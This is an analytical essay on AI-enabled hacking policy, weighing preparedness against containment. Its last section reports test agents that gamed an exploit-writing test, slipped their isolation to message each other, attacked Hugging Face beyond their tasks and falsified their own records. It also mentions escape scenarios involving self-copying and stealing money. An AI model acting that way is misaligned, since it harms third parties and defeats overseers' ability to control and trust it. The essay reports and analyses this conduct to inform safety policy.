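A commentary for RUSI predicts that attackers' advantage in finding flaws will shrink as defenders adopt the same tools. Competition would then move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and recruiting insiders. Events in 2026 partly support this. Martin reports that as late as 22 September nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches, although the NCSC later said that one had begun that month.

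Software makers therefore gained first, partly because Anthropic had given them Mythos Preview before attackers had anything comparable. But criminals were using attack frameworks against organisations that run networks before those organisations had automated defences they could trust. This is a good argument for giving defenders each new model first, and more time with it. It doesn't show that permanent barriers are needed, because better testing could make automated defence safer.

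### Organisations that adopt technology late

Average figures for attackers and defenders can hide how unequal the defenders are. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor logins, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

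Such an organisation may be large and well known. In March 2017 the American credit reporting company Equifax received a government warning about a flaw in the software behind some of its web applications. Its staff patched most of the affected systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's machines, but Equifax hadn't finished either.

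According to Murphy and Stone, many companies with similar weaknesses have avoided harm because there were too few skilled attackers to exploit them all. Cheap AI agents remove this protection, as Zhuo and colleagues also argue. Attacks run by AI may also show fewer of the human habits that help investigators identify a culprit, so more people may risk launching one.

Murphy and Stone also cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe of how increased investment by both attackers and defenders affects the balance between them. When investment is low, additional spending tends to help the attacker, who can use any flaw the defender has missed. When investment is high, it tends to help the defender, who may eventually find nearly all the flaws. An AI arms race may therefore benefit a defender that invests heavily, such as Google, while ruining one that invests little, such as a small hospital.

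The best reply is that AI could make expertise easier for defenders to get too. Lohn suggests that widely available expert AI would let any organisation configure its defences as well as a large technology company does. A small organisation might become harder to attack than a large one because it has fewer systems. Cloud companies and software suppliers can also protect customers who do very little themselves, for example through automatic updates.

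That may happen eventually, but somebody still has to connect the tool, pay for it and act on what it finds. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to increase their spending only after an attack has hurt them. A short delay does little for these companies. Equifax had years to act on its audit, so several more months would probably not have helped.

Of the objections so far, inequality gives the strongest reason to want a permanent barrier, because these organisations depended on attackers' lack of skill, but it doesn't show that such a barrier is possible. Weaker barriers can still help. Safeguards that stop only amateurs are more useful to a dentist's practice, whose likely attackers are amateurs, than to a defence ministry. Murphy and Stone also recommend improving the organisations' defences, so their work supports preparedness as much as containment.

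### Calling the spread inevitable

Predicting that AI capabilities will spread can make their spread more likely. If governments assume that no limit can work, they won't try the ones that might. A developer can also justify publishing a powerful model on the grounds that a competitor will publish one anyway.

Yet the spread of these capabilities depends on decisions by a few companies and governments. Moonshot chose to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the Chinese government could have stopped it. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might cooperate out of self-interest if the United States first showed it was treating advanced chips like nuclear material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. Lohn also thinks rival countries might agree to keep AI attack agents from terrorists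 and some criminals.

Martin notes that the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official has expressed concerns about AI and cybersecurity similar to those of the Five Eyes agencies. These shared concerns could help start negotiations, but reaching an agreement would still be difficult. China would have to restrict companies whose open models have won customers around the world, and both countries' spy agencies would want to keep their own tools.

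People who argue for preparing first can answer that they don't think every limit is hopeless. Toner, for example, supports delays. They question whether a limit can last. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* considers having AI models report malicious requests to the authorities. Large companies could build this into their own models, but it wouldn't work on open models that people run privately, so it could gain "a few months at best". As training gets cheaper, an agreement would have to cover more developers.

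Accepting the spread as "inevitable" also allows AI companies to sell more capable models while hospitals, utilities and taxpayers pay for protection against them. The liability rule that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would shift some of that cost back to developers. A company that expected to pay for a disaster would have a reason to test its safeguards more thoroughly or wait before releasing a model.

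Such a rule would be difficult to apply to hacking. Investigators would have to find out which model an attacker had used, perhaps on a private computer, and whether it had contributed anything that older tools couldn't. A company in Beijing might ignore an American judgment, while an American company might stop publishing open models because it couldn't control what people did with them.

The complaint about costs is persuasive even without liability or containment. A government could charge large AI developers a fee and spend the money on small utilities and open-source maintainers. The complaint about fatalism is a reason to pursue an agreement with China and use short delays in the meantime. It would justify a permanent barrier only if the countries with leading AI developers agreed to enforce one.

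### Defensive tools that help attackers

Giving defenders better AI may also give it to attackers. Schneier on Security compares this with medicine, since doctors can't learn to treat poisoning without learning how poisons work. Criminals' use of ARTEX and similar frameworks supports this concern. Lohn adds that anyone who uses a secret attack agent on an unprotected network risks letting an opponent copy the agent.

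Many preparedness measures don't create this problem. A criminal gains nothing from a hospital's paper records or a water company's spare pump. When defenders need AI, a company can help them while holding back most of its models' attack abilities, as Claude Security and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue show.

Some defenders do need attack capabilities, especially those who test whether an intruder could get in. Lohn points out that developers could use capable attack agents to test a product before selling it, and fix or remove whatever proved too risky. If only attackers had such agents, products would not be tested realistically until someone attacked them.

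Restricting the most capable exploit-writing tools therefore makes sense while attackers have nothing comparable. Once an equally good tool is freely available, the restriction mostly hurts defenders. The danger from shared tools is a reason to delay sharing and to choose carefully what to share, but a weak reason to restrict tools permanently. Containment is also limited because, as the medical comparison shows, a developer can't remove everything a model knows about attacks without making it worse at defence.

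### Harm that nobody can repair

Planning for recovery is reasonable when the harm is a stolen password or an encrypted laptop, but some harm is permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack on internet-connected thermostats that switches many of them on and off every few minutes. The surges could burn out transformers in the electricity grid, and patients who depended on that electricity might die before the transformers were replaced.

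Publishing a model is also irreversible, whereas a developer that has waited too long can still publish. This is a reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, as long as waiting produces some new information.

A short delay may do little to reduce the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose that once attackers have a capability, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an irreparable disaster. The chance of at least one such disaster over ten years is 9.6 per cent. Keeping the capability from attackers for the first five months reduces this only to 9.2 per cent. Better defences that halved the yearly chance would reduce it to 4.9 per cent, and a barrier that lasted the whole decade would reduce it to zero. This hypothetical comparison illustrates why people who worry most about catastrophe want barriers that last.

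One good reply is Lohn's observation that the effects of cyberattacks have historically been fairly small and reversible, partly because defenders refuse to take the greatest risks. For instance, nobody connects a nuclear arsenal to the open internet. Another is that relief valves and manual controls can limit the worst outcome elsewhere.

The other reply concerns attackers' motives. One reader of Toner's essay feared that attack might be so much easier than defence that preparation could never catch up. Another replied that terrible vulnerabilities already exist and hardly anyone uses them. Perhaps few people want to cause mass harm, so making it easier would matter less. But Lohn thinks terrorists may have carried out so few cyberattacks because they lacked the expertise, which AI could supply.

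The risk of irreparable harm is probably the best argument for a permanent barrier. The argument is stronger for biology than for hacking, because a biological virus can spread from person to person and its victims can't be restored from a backup. For hacking, it applies mainly to a small number of systems whose failure could kill many people. Since a lasting barrier against hacking tools doesn't seem achievable at present, governments should give those systems physical protection first, even if ordinary security concerns wouldn't justify the cost.

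### When the attacker is an AI system

Most arguments for preparedness assume a human attacker who wants money, secrets or destruction, but no such person was behind the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed independent account. OpenAI let investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, work at the company for a total of six days.

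OpenAI started an exploit-writing test with tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep apart. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

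According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The Decoder's earlier report, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had repeated OpenAI's account that the agents attacked to steal the solutions. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it went beyond their assigned tasks. Some also worked on ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked.

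The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on other AI agents to read it, and those agents were often unreliable, so some details may change. The main facts are still alarming, because the agents under investigation attacked Hugging Face and worked together without anyone asking them to.

Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests that summer. METR had documented dozens more cases of AI agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

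Preparedness can still work against AI attackers. In most of the incidents that Martin describes, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The ordinary measures that stop criminals would have stopped the models too, whereas withholding them from the public would not have.

Preventing such attacks requires controls on how companies develop and test AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cutting risky systems off from outside networks, limiting what they know about their surroundings, and having people and other AI systems monitor them. The July agents got around OpenAI's attempt to separate them, so companies also need to check such controls before relying on them. A government can reasonably make these controls permanent because they apply to the few companies working on the most advanced models, so they don't have to cover more people as older capabilities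 get cheaper. Toner is open to controls on the largest computing clusters for the same reason.

Open-weight models are harder to deal with, because one person can start an agent on a private computer and leave it running unsupervised. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a sufficiently capable agent could copy itself to other machines, steal money to pay for more computing power and become impossible to stop. METR's investigation doesn't show that today's open-weight models could do this. If a future model could, an organisation's backups and patches might not be enough, and delaying its publication would be worthwhile even if that gave researchers only a few more months to find a way to stop the agent.
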